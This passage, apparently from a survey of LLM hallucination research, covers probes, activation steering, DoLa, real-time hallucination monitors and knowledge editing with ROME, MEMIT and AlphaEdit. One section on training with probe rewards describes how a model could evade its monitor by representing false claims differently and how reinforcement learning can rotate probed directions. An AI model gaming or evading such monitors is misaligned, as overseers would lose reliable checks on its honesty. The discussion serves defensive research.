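These are large improvements, but they may not come from the rotation, because the researchers didn't test the unrotated direction on the same questions. They had compared the two directions on an easier set of 20 invented entities. There, the model declined 85% of questions with the unrotated direction and 90% with the rotated one, a difference of one question.

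Perfect detection may also be easier than it sounds, since an invented name can be recognizable from its spelling. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested this with real and invented Polish names. A classifier that saw only the letters ranked the names correctly 79% of the time. Probes on the activations of the largest model from each of four families did so 86 to 93% of the time, so the activations contained somewhat more information about whether a name was real than the spelling did.

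Only one of these four models, Gemma-4-12B, ever declined to answer. The other three gave 1,600 answers each and never declined, although one of them, Qwen3-14B, got most answers right for only 7 of 240 real names. Gemma declined in 52 to 64% of its answers about real people, depending on their profession, but in only 3% of its answers about cities.

Brzezinka then steered Gemma-4-12B along a familiarity direction. Steering towards "unfamiliar" raised abstention on well-known athletes from 24% to 100%, and steering towards "familiar" lowered it on obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero. Random directions of the same strength never produced an abstention and often garbled the text. This is strong evidence that familiarity can control abstention in a 2026 model. However, the steering acted on every token, and Brzezinka acknowledges that the result doesn't show that the model's natural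 familiarity signal controls abstention.

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *The Phenomenology of Hallucinations*, argue that this weak link to the output is the main cause of hallucination. In their account, models reliably distinguish uncertain inputs from factual ones, but the difference ends up in activation directions that barely affect the next token. They also found that uncertain inputs vary along two to three times as many dimensions as factual ones and don't converge on a common state that could trigger abstention.

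Some results from newer models fit this account. *U-Space* (2026) decoded the activations of Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1 into words at the point where the models finish thinking. A term for uncertainty was among the top 15 words in at most 0.1% of cases. Even with the top 100 words, this method hardly beat chance on Gemma 4 (54.8%). Measuring the activations along directions linked to such terms scored 13.6 points higher, so the activations contained a sign of uncertainty that was too weak to reach the top of the list.

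Pretraining doesn't necessarily teach a model to express doubt when such a sign is present. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, a 2026 study of small language models, compared prompts on familiar and unfamiliar topics in English, Japanese and Classical Chinese. The models predicted the unfamiliar text less well, but none expressed significantly more doubt about it. Japanese models trained on Wikipedia almost never hedged, presumably because encyclopedias contain little hedging. Fine-tuning has to teach models to express doubt, and scoring that rewards guessing discourages them from doing so.

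### Recall or truth

Most of these experiments concern unfamiliar names. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) examines whether activations also reveal errors about subjects that appear often in a model's training data. For example, a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", which it strongly associates with him, although he was born in Honolulu.

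Researchers gave 12,293 fill-in-the-blank prompts to Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. To sort the wrong answers, they blocked attention to the prompt's subject and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They called an error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, because the error then depended on what the model had stored about the subject. They called the other errors unassociated. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated and 7,381 unassociated errors.

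The next table shows how often each detector ranked an error as more doubtful than a correct answer. The first three detectors are probes, and the last two don't use the model's activations.

| Detector | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations at the subject | 65% | 91% | 57% | 81% |
| Attention to the subject | 58% | 92% | 58% | 87% |
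| Activations at the last token | 69% | 93% | 63% | 92% |
| Probability of the answer | 49% | 86% | 46% | 89% |
| Popularity of the subject | 48% | 87% | 52% | 84% |

Every detector worked well on unassociated errors but not on associated ones. Cheang and colleagues conclude that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, not whether the result is true.

Part of this similarity follows from how the researchers defined the groups. They defined associated errors as those that depend on the subject as strongly as correct answers do, so a probe on attention to the subject would be expected to confuse the two. But associated errors also resembled correct answers on measurements that the definition didn't use. Corrupting the activations at the subject or at the last token affected both in much the same way, and affected unassociated errors much less.

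The conclusion conflicts with a common reading of earlier studies, including those by Azaria and Mitchell (2023) and Orgad and colleagues (2024), which used signals inside a model to detect false outputs. Such detectors can succeed without measuring truth if most of the errors in a test are unassociated, as 84% of Llama's were. With that mixture, a probe that scored 93% on unassociated errors and 69% on associated ones would score 89% overall. It would look like a good truth detector but miss many errors about well-known subjects, which people presumably ask about most. Associated errors made up 29% of Llama's errors about the most popular third of subjects, compared with only about 1% for the least popular third.

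Still, 69% is better than chance, so the activations may contain some information about truth beyond recall. The probes in *Inside-Out*, which compared answers to the same question, also suggest this. Cheang's probes read the activations before the model produced an answer, while a probe that reads both the question and a proposed answer has more information.

Fine-tuning had the same difficulty. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline 1,000 questions on which it had made unassociated errors and to keep answering 1,000 others that it had got right. On new questions, it declined 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors. But it declined only 28% of those that had led to associated errors, no more than the 29.5% of questions it declined after previously answering them correctly. Training it on associated errors instead raised the 28% to only 33%.

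### Which errors a model could flag

A model could in principle flag most of its errors on questions about subjects that rarely appear in its training data, because its activations on those questions differ from its activations when it recalls a fact successfully. Developers would have to use that difference to make the model abstain without making it decline too many questions it can answer.

When the subject is familiar but the fact is missing, a signal based only on the name wrongly indicates that the model knows the fact. A better signal would also depend on the relation. For instance, if a model has stored nothing about the first Oasis gig, its probabilities may be spread over several Manchester clubs. The feature for undisclosed information in Gemma may respond to this kind of uncertainty, but at 73% it would miss many errors or block many correct answers.

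Associated errors are the least likely to be detected from a single run, because the model retrieves a real association with the subject and is often confident in it. Asking directly about the deciding fact might expose some of them, since the models that Hu and colleagues tested could often recall it when asked. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) sorts errors by whether a model repeats them across samples and whether it gives their tokens a high probability. A detector that looks for either disagreement between samples or low probability would miss an error that is both repeated and confident. If limited memory has given a false claim the same internal score as the facts, as in Guo and Li's theorem, the model would need an outside source to tell them apart.

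## Reducing errors by changing activations as the model runs

A model's activations often contain signs that an answer is wrong, and sometimes they contain the right answer too. Several methods try to use this information as the model writes. Most of them don't change the weights, so they can only use knowledge the model has already stored. They also need access to the activations, or at least to the probability of every token, so usually only the developer can apply them to a commercial model.

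### Shifting attention heads towards truth

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) studied LLaMA-7B, an early open model, using TruthfulQA, the test built around common misconceptions. They paired its 817 questions with true and false answers, making 5,918 pairs, and trained a separate probe on the output of each attention head to tell true answers from false ones. Probes on many heads did no better than chance, but the best one classified 83.3% of the answers correctly. The model's own answers were about 40 percentage points less accurate. That gap exaggerates how much knowledge the model had but didn't use, because a probe can be right half the time by guessing, which isn't true of a model that has to write an answer.

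The researchers kept the 48 heads with the best probes. For each, they took the average output on true answers minus the average on false ones, which gives a direction θ. While the model writes, they change the head's output a at every token:

a ← a + ασθ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the head's output along θ, and θ has length 1. They set α to 15, so each head's output moves by 15 standard deviations, far outside its ordinary range. The table shows the results for LLaMA-7B and for two versions of it that other developers fine-tuned to follow instructions.

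| Model | True answers | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6% → 49.1% | 30.5% → 43.5% |
| Alpaca | 32.7% → 66.6% | 32.5% → 65.1% |
| Vicuna | 55.6% → 88.6% | 51.5% → 74.0% |

The second column matters because "I have no comment" counts as true. Judging by its figures, the share of Vicuna's answers that were informative fell from about 93% to 84%, and a larger α produced more empty replies. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt raised LLaMA-7B's score to 49.5%, more than the intervention did, and combining the two raised it only slightly further, to 51.4%.

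The choice of direction also mattered. In a separate comparison, shifting activations along the difference between the averages raised the combined score from 30.5% to 42.3%, while shifting them along the direction the probe used to classify answers raised it only to 34.8%. As with the entity features in Gemma, the direction that best detects a property is not necessarily the best one for controlling it.

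The method takes almost no extra computation, because developers can build the added vectors into the model's constant terms. It makes the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, but it also modestly improved results on other tests. When LLaMA-7B had to rank the right answer to a Natural Questions query above a plausible false one, its accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3%.

The vector is the same for every question, so it can't contain the answer to any of them. When the steered model gives a correct answer instead of a misconception, that answer must come from the weights or the prompt. But making the model more sceptical in general would also raise its score on TruthfulQA, since so many of the benchmark's questions invite a popular falsehood.

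Later work has tried to refine the shift. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) adjusts its strength for each answer, because a fixed strength can turn right answers into wrong ones. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) uses a method based on control theory, which raised the combined score of Llama-3-8B by about 17% and kept informativeness above 96%.

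A more basic doubt is whether any single direction for truth is useful for steering. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026), which mainly studied Llama-3.3-70B, found a direction that separates true from false statements across many domains, but steering along it made performance slightly worse. Directions specific to one domain did raise the model's confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones. To use them, however, a developer would have to know which domain a question belongs to.

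### Subtracting an early layer's prediction

The second method, DoLa, changes the token probabilities instead of the activations. Chuang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *DoLa*, applied the logit lens to LLaMA's layers and noticed that predictions of names and dates kept changing until the last few layers, while predictions of words such as "the" settled by the middle. They inferred that the late layers add facts to a guess that is merely plausible, so subtracting the earlier guess should leave more of the facts. For a token x,

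score(x) = log q_last(x) − log q_early(x)

where q_last and q_early are the probabilities from the last layer and an earlier one. For each new token, the method picks the early layer whose prediction differs most from the last layer's, within a range that the researchers chose in advance. It excludes every token whose final probability is less than a tenth of the highest one.

One of their examples asks for the capital of Washington State. With invented numbers, and with the remaining probability spread over tokens too unlikely to qualify, the calculation looks like this:

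| Token | Early layer | Last layer | Last ÷ early | Probability after contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 11% |
| Olympia | 0.05 | 0.35 | 7 | 89% |
| Tacoma | 0.001 | 0.02 | 20 | excluded |

Ordinary decoding would favour Seattle. After the contrast, each token's probability is proportional to its ratio, so Olympia becomes the most likely. Without the exclusion rule, it would be Tacoma, which has the highest ratio even though the last layer gives it a probability of only 2%.

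The next table shows the results when LLaMA models wrote free answers to TruthfulQA questions.

| Model | True and informative | False | "I have no comment" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 26.9% → 40.8% | 69.6% → 57.9% | 2.9% → 0.6% |
| LLaMA-13B | 32.4% → 44.6% | 61.2% → 51.2% | 6.7% → 2.1% |
| LLaMA-33B | 31.7% → 49.1% | 37.5% → 43.6% | 38.1% → 8.2% |
| LLaMA-65B | 34.8% → 49.2% | 49.8% → 45.7% | 19.1% → 4.8% |

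With DoLa, all four models gave more useful true answers, but LLaMA-33B also gave more false ones because it stopped declining to answer. It corrected the signing date of the Declaration of Independence from July 4 to August 2, 1776. It originally had no comment on the effects of red shoes, but with DoLa it replied that they make it harder to hide.

The method's assumption is also weaker than the Olympia example suggests. In *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, Huang (2026) objects that "layer disagreement is not a factuality label". A token's probability can grow through the layers even when the token is wrong. For example, when Llama 2 named Toronto as Canada's capital in Chinese, Toronto overtook Ottawa only near the last layer, so contrasting that layer with a middle one would probably have strengthened the error. Chuang and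 colleagues also say that DoLa can't correct misinformation learned in training.

Retests of DoLa give mixed results. In *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026) found that DoLa raised multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA from 31.5% to 36.8% for Gemma-7B and from 30.8% to 35.1% for Mistral-7B. On FACTOR, where a model picks the factual continuation of a passage, the effect ranged from a gain of 4 points to a loss of 1.7 points. They also found that on TruthfulQA DoLa chose the same layer of LLaMA-7B more than 80% of the time, so choosing a layer separately for each token may matter less than DoLa's inventors thought. They left tests of free writing to future work.

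*REAL* (2025) reports that DoLa helped Llama-2-7B-Chat but slightly hurt Llama-2-13B-Chat. In the same comparison, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 40.2% on the multiple-choice test without any intervention, higher than any model in Sakai's main results scored with DoLa. Ordinary progress in training has therefore raised this score more than DoLa's contrast has.

*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) examines methods similar to DoLa in models that take images as well as text. It attributes their gains in free writing entirely to the rule that excludes unlikely tokens. That rule makes random sampling behave more like always picking the top token, which a developer can do without contrastive decoding. The finding may not carry over to DoLa, but it shows why a fair baseline should also pick the top token.

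These papers, including those from 2025 and 2026, tested open models released in 2024 or earlier. It is unknown whether either method would still help a leading model.

### Flagging invented names and dates

Another approach monitors the model's writing without changing it. A long answer may contain dozens of names, dates and references, some real and some invented, and a single score for the whole answer can't show which are invented. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes that score every token as the model produces it.

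To get labels, the researchers had models write long answers on subjects such as biology, court cases and famous people. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out each name, date, quantity or citation and searched the web for it. The researchers counted an entity as hallucinated if Claude found it to be wrong or couldn't verify it. These labels are noisy. A human checker agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50, and in a test with 904 planted errors, Claude found 81% but also flagged 16% of correct entities.

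The simplest probe is linear and reads the residual stream near the end of the network:

pᵢ = sigmoid(w · hᵢ + b)

where hᵢ is the vector at token i and the sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. An entity's score is the highest pᵢ among its tokens, because in a phrase like "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong. A stronger version also uses LoRA to train the earlier layers.

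The table shows how often each method ranked a hallucinated item above a correct one for Llama-3.3-70B. Token entropy is the entropy of the next-token prediction, and semantic entropy measures how much ten sampled continuations differ in meaning.

| Test | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 71% | 71% | 87% | 90% |
| Long medical answers | 65% | 60% | 87% | 91% |
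| Trivia questions | 84% | 81% | 95% | 98% |
| Mathematics problems | 69% | 79% | 86% | 88% |

The trivia results make detection look easier than it is, because the researchers kept only questions that the model got right or wrong all five times. For the long factual answers, the stronger probe caught 72% of hallucinated entities when set to flag 10% of the correct ones. Results were similar for Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-Small-24B. Asking the two Llama models whether a sentence from their own long answers contained a hallucination worked much worse (58 to 68%).

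More complicated probes may not detect errors much better than simple ones. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) compared right and wrong answers in three models of about 7 billion parameters and found that the signal separating them was almost entirely a shift in the average activation. Removing the direction of that shift reduced detection to chance, and logistic regression matched or beat twelve more complicated designs.

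It is less clear what the probes detect. A probe trained on one model can find hallucinated entities in text written by another with a loss of only 2 to 4 points, so it can't depend on a trace inside the second model of how that model failed to recall the fact. The probe may respond to the kind of detail that models tend to invent, or to what the first model has stored about the subject. The second explanation fits two other results. Probes on larger models did better, and every probe did worse on text written by larger models, which may contain true facts that a smaller model hasn't stored.

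Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that the method can also miss errors that contain no invented name, such as an answer that connects two real people who never met. These errors resemble the associated errors that Cheang and colleagues found hard to distinguish from correct recall.

Obeso and colleagues tested a monitor by stopping the model and substituting "I don't know" whenever any token's score passed 0.5. On SimpleQA, Llama-3.3-70B then attempted 19.1% of questions instead of 76.1%, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 27.9% to 50.4%. Wrong answers fell from 54.9% of all questions to 9.5%, but right answers also fell, from 21.2% to 9.6%. The researchers call this trade-off impractical.

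### Training on a probe's readings

A monitor that only interrupts can't teach the model to make fewer errors. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to train Gemma-3-12B, an open model from 2025. Unlike the methods above, theirs changes the weights, but the reward comes from activations. The procedure has four steps:

1. One probe finds the entities in a long answer, and a second estimates whether each is hallucinated.
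2. For each flagged entity, the model decides in a separate context whether to keep, retract or correct it, and writes out its decision.
3. Two further probes score the retractions and corrections. They have learned to imitate the verdicts of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model with web search.
4. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely.

The reward also depends on the original Gemma's judgment of whether the response is readable and on topic. Using probes for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, while using Gemini would have cost an estimated $344,000.

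The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 points of this came from the trained model making fewer errors when it wrote unaided. Another 13 came from retractions and corrections that resolved an error. The largest part, 35 points, came from inserting the retractions and corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which seems to have made the rest of the answer more careful. Even without the training, the original model produced roughly 31% fewer hallucinations when it used the same monitor and had its own corrections inserted.

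The monitor was again the bottleneck, catching 56% of the hallucinations. With the best of 32 attempts at each response, the model corrected 22% of those the monitor caught, properly retracted 36%, and mishandled the rest. Out of 100 hallucinations, the monitor missed about 44, and the model corrected about 12, retracted 20 and mishandled 24.

The model's unaided answers contained 63.4 checkable claims on average, compared with 63.6 before training, so it did not improve by saying less. With the inserted responses, its answers contained 59.1. Most scores on standard tests hardly changed, but the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2% to 67.2%. In rare cases, repeated insertions made the text break down.

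A model trained against a monitor might learn to evade it. If the reward had come from the activations of the model in training, the model could have earned it by representing a false claim differently while writing the same words. Prasad and colleagues prevented this by running the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it reads the new model's text, so the model in training can affect its reward only through what it writes.

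There is little sign that the model learned wordings that the frozen probes misclassify, although it could have. The final evaluation used Gemini rather than the probes to count hallucinations, and the chosen responses succeeded more often as training went on. The reward probes also selected equally good responses when run on the trained model's own activations, so a developer can keep using them after training without running two models. However, Gemini had also supplied the labels for the probes, so only the researchers' manual checks could reveal mistakes that Gemini makes consistently. The researchers say that longer training might still teach the model to evade the probes.

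*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites a similar finding: a probe fitted before training stays largely reliable even when its score is part of the reward, as long as no gradient passes through it. A gradient would let the training algorithm directly compute which changes to the activations raise the score. The paper also cites evidence that reinforcement learning can rotate the direction that carries a signal, so an old probe may miss information that a newly fitted one could still detect.

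Besides probes, researchers have tried using a model's attention as a reward. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) does this in systems that retrieve documents.

### Errors removed and answers lost

Huang proposes keeping two quantities apart: coverage, which is the share of questions a model answers, and the error rate among those answers. Their product is what a user experiences:

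wrong answers per question = coverage × error rate when answering

With the monitor, Llama-3.3-70B answers 19.1% of questions and gets 49.6% of those wrong, so 9.5% of all questions get a wrong answer. If the model had declined the same number of questions at random, its error rate on the ones it answered would have stayed at 72.1%, but wrong answers would still have fallen to 13.8% of all questions. Most of the apparent reduction therefore comes from answering less. The probe's contribution is that 9.6% of all questions still get a right answer, compared with 5.3% if the model declined at random.

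The table shows the methods' results in these terms, with every figure given as a share of all questions. It also includes, for comparison, Kalai and colleagues' fix, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree.

| Method, model and test | Wrong answers | Right answers | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting heads, LLaMA-7B, TruthfulQA | 68.4% → 50.9% | 30.5% → 43.5% | almost none |
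| DoLa, LLaMA-7B, TruthfulQA | 69.6% → 57.9% | 26.9% → 40.8% | 6% (Chuang), 24% (Sakai) |
| DoLa, LLaMA-33B, TruthfulQA | 37.5% → 43.6% | 31.7% → 49.1% | 7% |
| Declining at flagged tokens, Llama-3.3-70B, SimpleQA | 54.9% → 9.5% | 21.2% → 9.6% | almost none |
| Answering twice, GPT-5, SimpleQA | 44% → 14% | 49% → 42% | about double |

Prasad and colleagues counted claims in long answers, so their results don't fit these columns. Their system removed more than half of the hallucinations and kept most of the claims, but it had to run the monitor and generate up to 32 responses for each flagged entity.

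Readers can't use the rows to rank the methods, since the models and tests differ. TruthfulQA covers well-known misconceptions, whose corrections probably appear many times in a model's training data, while SimpleQA covers obscure details. That difference may explain why right answers increased in the first three rows and decreased in the last two. Still, GPT-5 lost only a seventh of its right answers when it answered twice, while the monitored Llama lost more than half, so answering twice is a strong alternative to probes for developers who can spare the extra computation.

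### Why a missing fact leaves only abstention

One vector can make a model decline any question, because the reply "I don't know" is the same for all of them. But if a model never stored which Manchester club Oasis first played in, shifting the activations of its attention heads can't supply the name. DoLa would favour the club whose probability rose most between two layers, and that club would be no more likely to be the right one. Correcting the answer requires information from outside the model, so changing the activations can at best make the model withhold its answer.

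Whether changing activations corrects an error about an encoded fact depends on where recall failed. If the model retrieved the right answer but ranked a wrong one slightly higher, as it did with Apple and Sony in the Beats Music example, a small change can correct the error. But if the question never triggered the lookup, the activations contain nothing to amplify. The model then needs another cue or another pass through its layers, which thinking and back-patching provide. Prasad's method also gives the model a second attempt, by making it reconsider the flagged claim in a new context.

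Their results are consistent with this. The training pushed the model towards three corrections for every two retractions, yet successful retractions outnumbered successful corrections, which is what we would expect if the model had no better answer for many of the flagged claims. A direct test would sort questions by whether the model has encoded the fact, as in WikiProfile, and then apply each method to both groups. Correct answers should increase only in the encoded group, apart from lucky guesses and facts the model can infer.

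## Reducing errors by changing what is stored

If a model never stored where Oasis first played, a developer can get it to produce the venue from memory only by changing its weights. Knowledge editing does this without full retraining, so that the model outputs a different fact. Developers can also restate facts in the training text, choose fine-tuning examples more carefully, or build the model with a separate memory.

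### Deriving a single edit

Meng and colleagues call the editing method that they used to test their tracing results ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It changes only W, the second matrix of one MLP layer, which they treat as a linear memory. Let the columns of K be the keys already in the memory. Let k be the key for the edited subject, and v the value that makes the model produce the new object. The edit adds a matrix Δ to W so that

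(W + Δ)k = v, with ‖ΔK‖² as small as possible

The equation makes the edited key return the new value. Keeping ‖ΔK‖² small leaves the outputs for all the other keys nearly unchanged.

Let r = v − Wk, the gap between the wanted output and the current one, so that the equation becomes Δk = r. Let C = KKᵀ. Minimising ‖ΔK‖² under this constraint, with a column vector λ of Lagrange multipliers, gives

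ΔC = λkᵀ, and therefore Δ = λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

Substituting this into Δk = r gives λ = r / (kᵀC⁻¹k), so the update is

Δ = r(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

This is an outer product of two vectors, so it has rank one. The factor C⁻¹ turns the update away from directions that many stored keys share.

In the toy memory from earlier, Oasis has the key (1, 0) and another band has (0.6, 0.8). Adding r(1, 0) to W would correct Oasis but also shift the other band's output by 0.6r. ROME's formula gives r(1, −0.75) instead, which shifts the other band's output by r(0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8) = 0. If the memory also holds the third band, with the key (0.6, −0.8), the formula gives r(1, 0), the same as the simple edit, and the outputs for both other bands shift by 0.6r. With these three keys in two dimensions, any edit that corrects Oasis changes the output for at least one other band.

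Nobody has a list of a real model's keys, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from Wikipedia text. They computed k by averaging the layer's activations at the subject's last token over 50 short random contexts. They found v by gradient descent, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "[subject] is a".

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of false statements written for this purpose. After an edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new object a higher probability than the old one for 100% of the edited statements and 96.4% of their paraphrases. For similar subjects, whose answers should not change, it gave the correct object the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Fine-tuning one layer on the same statements also reached 100% on the edited statements, but the score for similar subjects fell to 40.4%.

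These scores only compare two objects, so they can miss new errors that a successful edit produces in free text. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he invented the first vaccine. Each edit also works in only one direction, so changing both "A is B" and "B is A" takes two edits.

### From one edit to thousands

MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, writes many facts at once. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, ROME requires the new key to return exactly the new value, while MEMIT only minimises the error. With the new keys and values in the columns of K₁ and V₁, it minimises

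‖ΔK‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖²

and the solution is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹, where R = V₁ − WK₁

MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, it edits layers 3 to 8 in order. Layer 3 makes a sixth of the required change, layer 4 makes a fifth of what remains, and so on, so that each layer contributes about equally.

After 10,000 edits with real facts, GPT-J answered 96.7% of the edited questions correctly, and its accuracy on unrelated questions fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%. When ROME made the edits one at a time, GPT-J correctly answered 21.0% of the edited questions and 0.9% of the unrelated ones.

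MEMIT made those edits in a single batch, but corrections usually arrive over time. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that when MEMIT edited GPT-J one fact at a time, the model steadily lost facts about neighbouring subjects. It still retained earlier edits better than with ROME, which made it forget almost three times as many.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to prevent this damage by restricting the directions in which an edit can change the matrix. They collected the keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, K₀, and computed a projection matrix P onto the directions perpendicular to all of them (the null space). Since PK₀ = 0,

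(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

whatever Δ is, so the edit cannot alter the layer's output for those keys. The method then minimises the error on the new facts, with penalties for large changes and for disturbing earlier edits. In practice, the stored keys vary at least slightly in nearly every direction. Fang and colleagues therefore count a direction as free if this variation is below a small threshold, which makes the protection approximate.

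The table shows CounterFact scores for Llama 3 8B after 2,000 edits in sequence.

| | New object preferred | Same, paraphrased | Right object preferred for similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

Each test compares two objects, so a model that had lost all its knowledge would score about 50% in every column. By that standard, ROME and MEMIT left little of the model's knowledge intact. AlphaEdit did far better, but its score for similar subjects still fell by more than 20 points. Its guarantee covers only the sampled keys, and the new fact can change the model's answers about subjects whose keys resemble the edited subject's key.

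In a *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) confirmed these scores and continued to 10,000 edits. At 5,000 edits, all four models they tested scored between 48% and 49% on the edited facts, no better than chance, but at 10,000, GPT-J was back at 97.8%. If the edits had simply used up the free directions, more edits should not have helped. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is an artefact. Llama 3 8B showed a clearer loss on MMLU, the broad test of knowledge, where its score had fallen from about 0.6 to about 0.1 by 10,000 edits.

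AlphaEdit's success also depends on the model's design. It reached 99.8% on Qwen2.5-3B but only 45.3% on Gemma 2 2B, which rescales the output of each MLP layer before adding it to the residual stream. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that this rescaling breaks the method's assumption that an edit contributes linearly to the stream.

### What an edit fails to carry along

A new fact usually has consequences. If Prince has a new brother, that brother has Prince as a sibling, and Prince's mother is still the same person. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark of such consequences. The evaluation included only edits that had worked and test questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. The table shows GPT-2's accuracy after edits with ROME, MEMIT and MEND, which trains a second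 network to calculate the change.

| What the model should say after Prince gains a sibling | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new sibling's sibling is Prince | 39.1% | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| The profession of Prince's sibling | 17.0% | 37.9% | 35.3% |
| The sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records | 13.6% | 37.7% | 39.1% |
| Prince's mother, who has not changed | 34.4% | 37.6% | 39.1% |

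The examples illustrate each type of question, and the scores are averages over many edits. The last row is perhaps the most worrying, because the models got these facts right before the edit, and the edit should not have changed their answers. Edits did carry over to other names for the subject, such as "Prince Roger Nelson", at least 86.8% of the time.

The old answer often disappeared without the right one replacing it. Among 200 failures of ROME on LLaMA-7B, the model gave the original answer in 20.5%, answered with something like "unknown" in 45%, and named a wrong object or wrote unrelated text in the rest. The consequences of an edit were also harder to get right for popular subjects, which have more facts attached to them. On questions like the one in the table's first row, ROME on GPT-J scored 53.8% for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones.

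Putting the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better than editing. On LLaMA-7B, it beat ROME by 29 points on average. The model could evidently draw many of these conclusions from a fact in the prompt, but not from one that ROME had written into its weights.

Zhong and colleagues found the same gap with longer chains of facts in *MQuAKE* (2023). If an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, the answer to a question about the prime minister's spouse should change too. Before editing, GPT-J answered about 43% of such questions correctly based on its original facts. After edits with MEMIT, it answered about 8% correctly, although it could state nearly all the edited facts. Scores improved when the model wrote out the steps and fell further when more edits were made at once. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) reports that accuracy also falls as questions require more steps.

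The earlier experiments on combining facts suggest that this happens because an edit can teach a model to output a name without making the name usable for a second lookup. Edits carried over better with Shi's method, which stores the new object as an entity, and in the family models that had learned a bilinear structure.

### Editing newer models

In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) replaced the comparison of two objects with a harder test, in which the edited model wrote its answer freely and a larger model judged whether the meaning was right. They compared the editors with SCR, which keeps new facts as text outside the model and puts the relevant ones in the prompt. The table shows accuracy after a sequence of edits for a Llama 8B model that DeepSeek had trained to think before answering.

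| | Edited facts | Paraphrases | Unrelated facts | Consequences of the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 3.0% | 3.0% | 15.5% | 4.4% |
| ROME | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 46.0% | 35.0% | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| Retrieval (SCR) | 90.0% | 90.0% | 15.5% | 45.3% |

AlphaEdit did better on Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary chat model, scoring 69.5% on the edited facts but still only 8.6% on their consequences. In the thinking model, the edit could change the next word, but the reasoning that followed would return to the old fact. *CRANE* (2026) reports similar problems in thinking models that also take images. Some edits destroyed the model's reasoning format, and in other cases the reasoning included objections to the new fact because it contradicted the old one.

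AlphaEdit did preserve the thinking model's mathematical ability, which ROME had almost destroyed after 100 edits. Retrieval makes each answer take longer, and the retrieved text takes up space in the prompt.

Ren and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for the damage. A layer's activations vary widely along some directions and hardly at all along others, so a small shift along a quiet direction can take the activation far outside its normal range. They measure this as

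relative change = √n |c| / σ

where c is the shift along a direction and σ/√n is the typical size of the activation there, over n sample inputs. For ROME, larger relative changes went with worse performance on all four kinds of question (correlations of −0.86 to −0.91). For AlphaEdit, none of the four correlations was significant, so the explanation may not cover the method that held up best.

### No agreed standard for a successful edit

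These benchmarks rest on the assumption that researchers know what an edited model should output. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) dispute this in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, arguing that editing is a form of belief revision. Philosophers have worked for decades on how a rational agent should adjust its other beliefs after accepting a new one, and they have not agreed on a solution.

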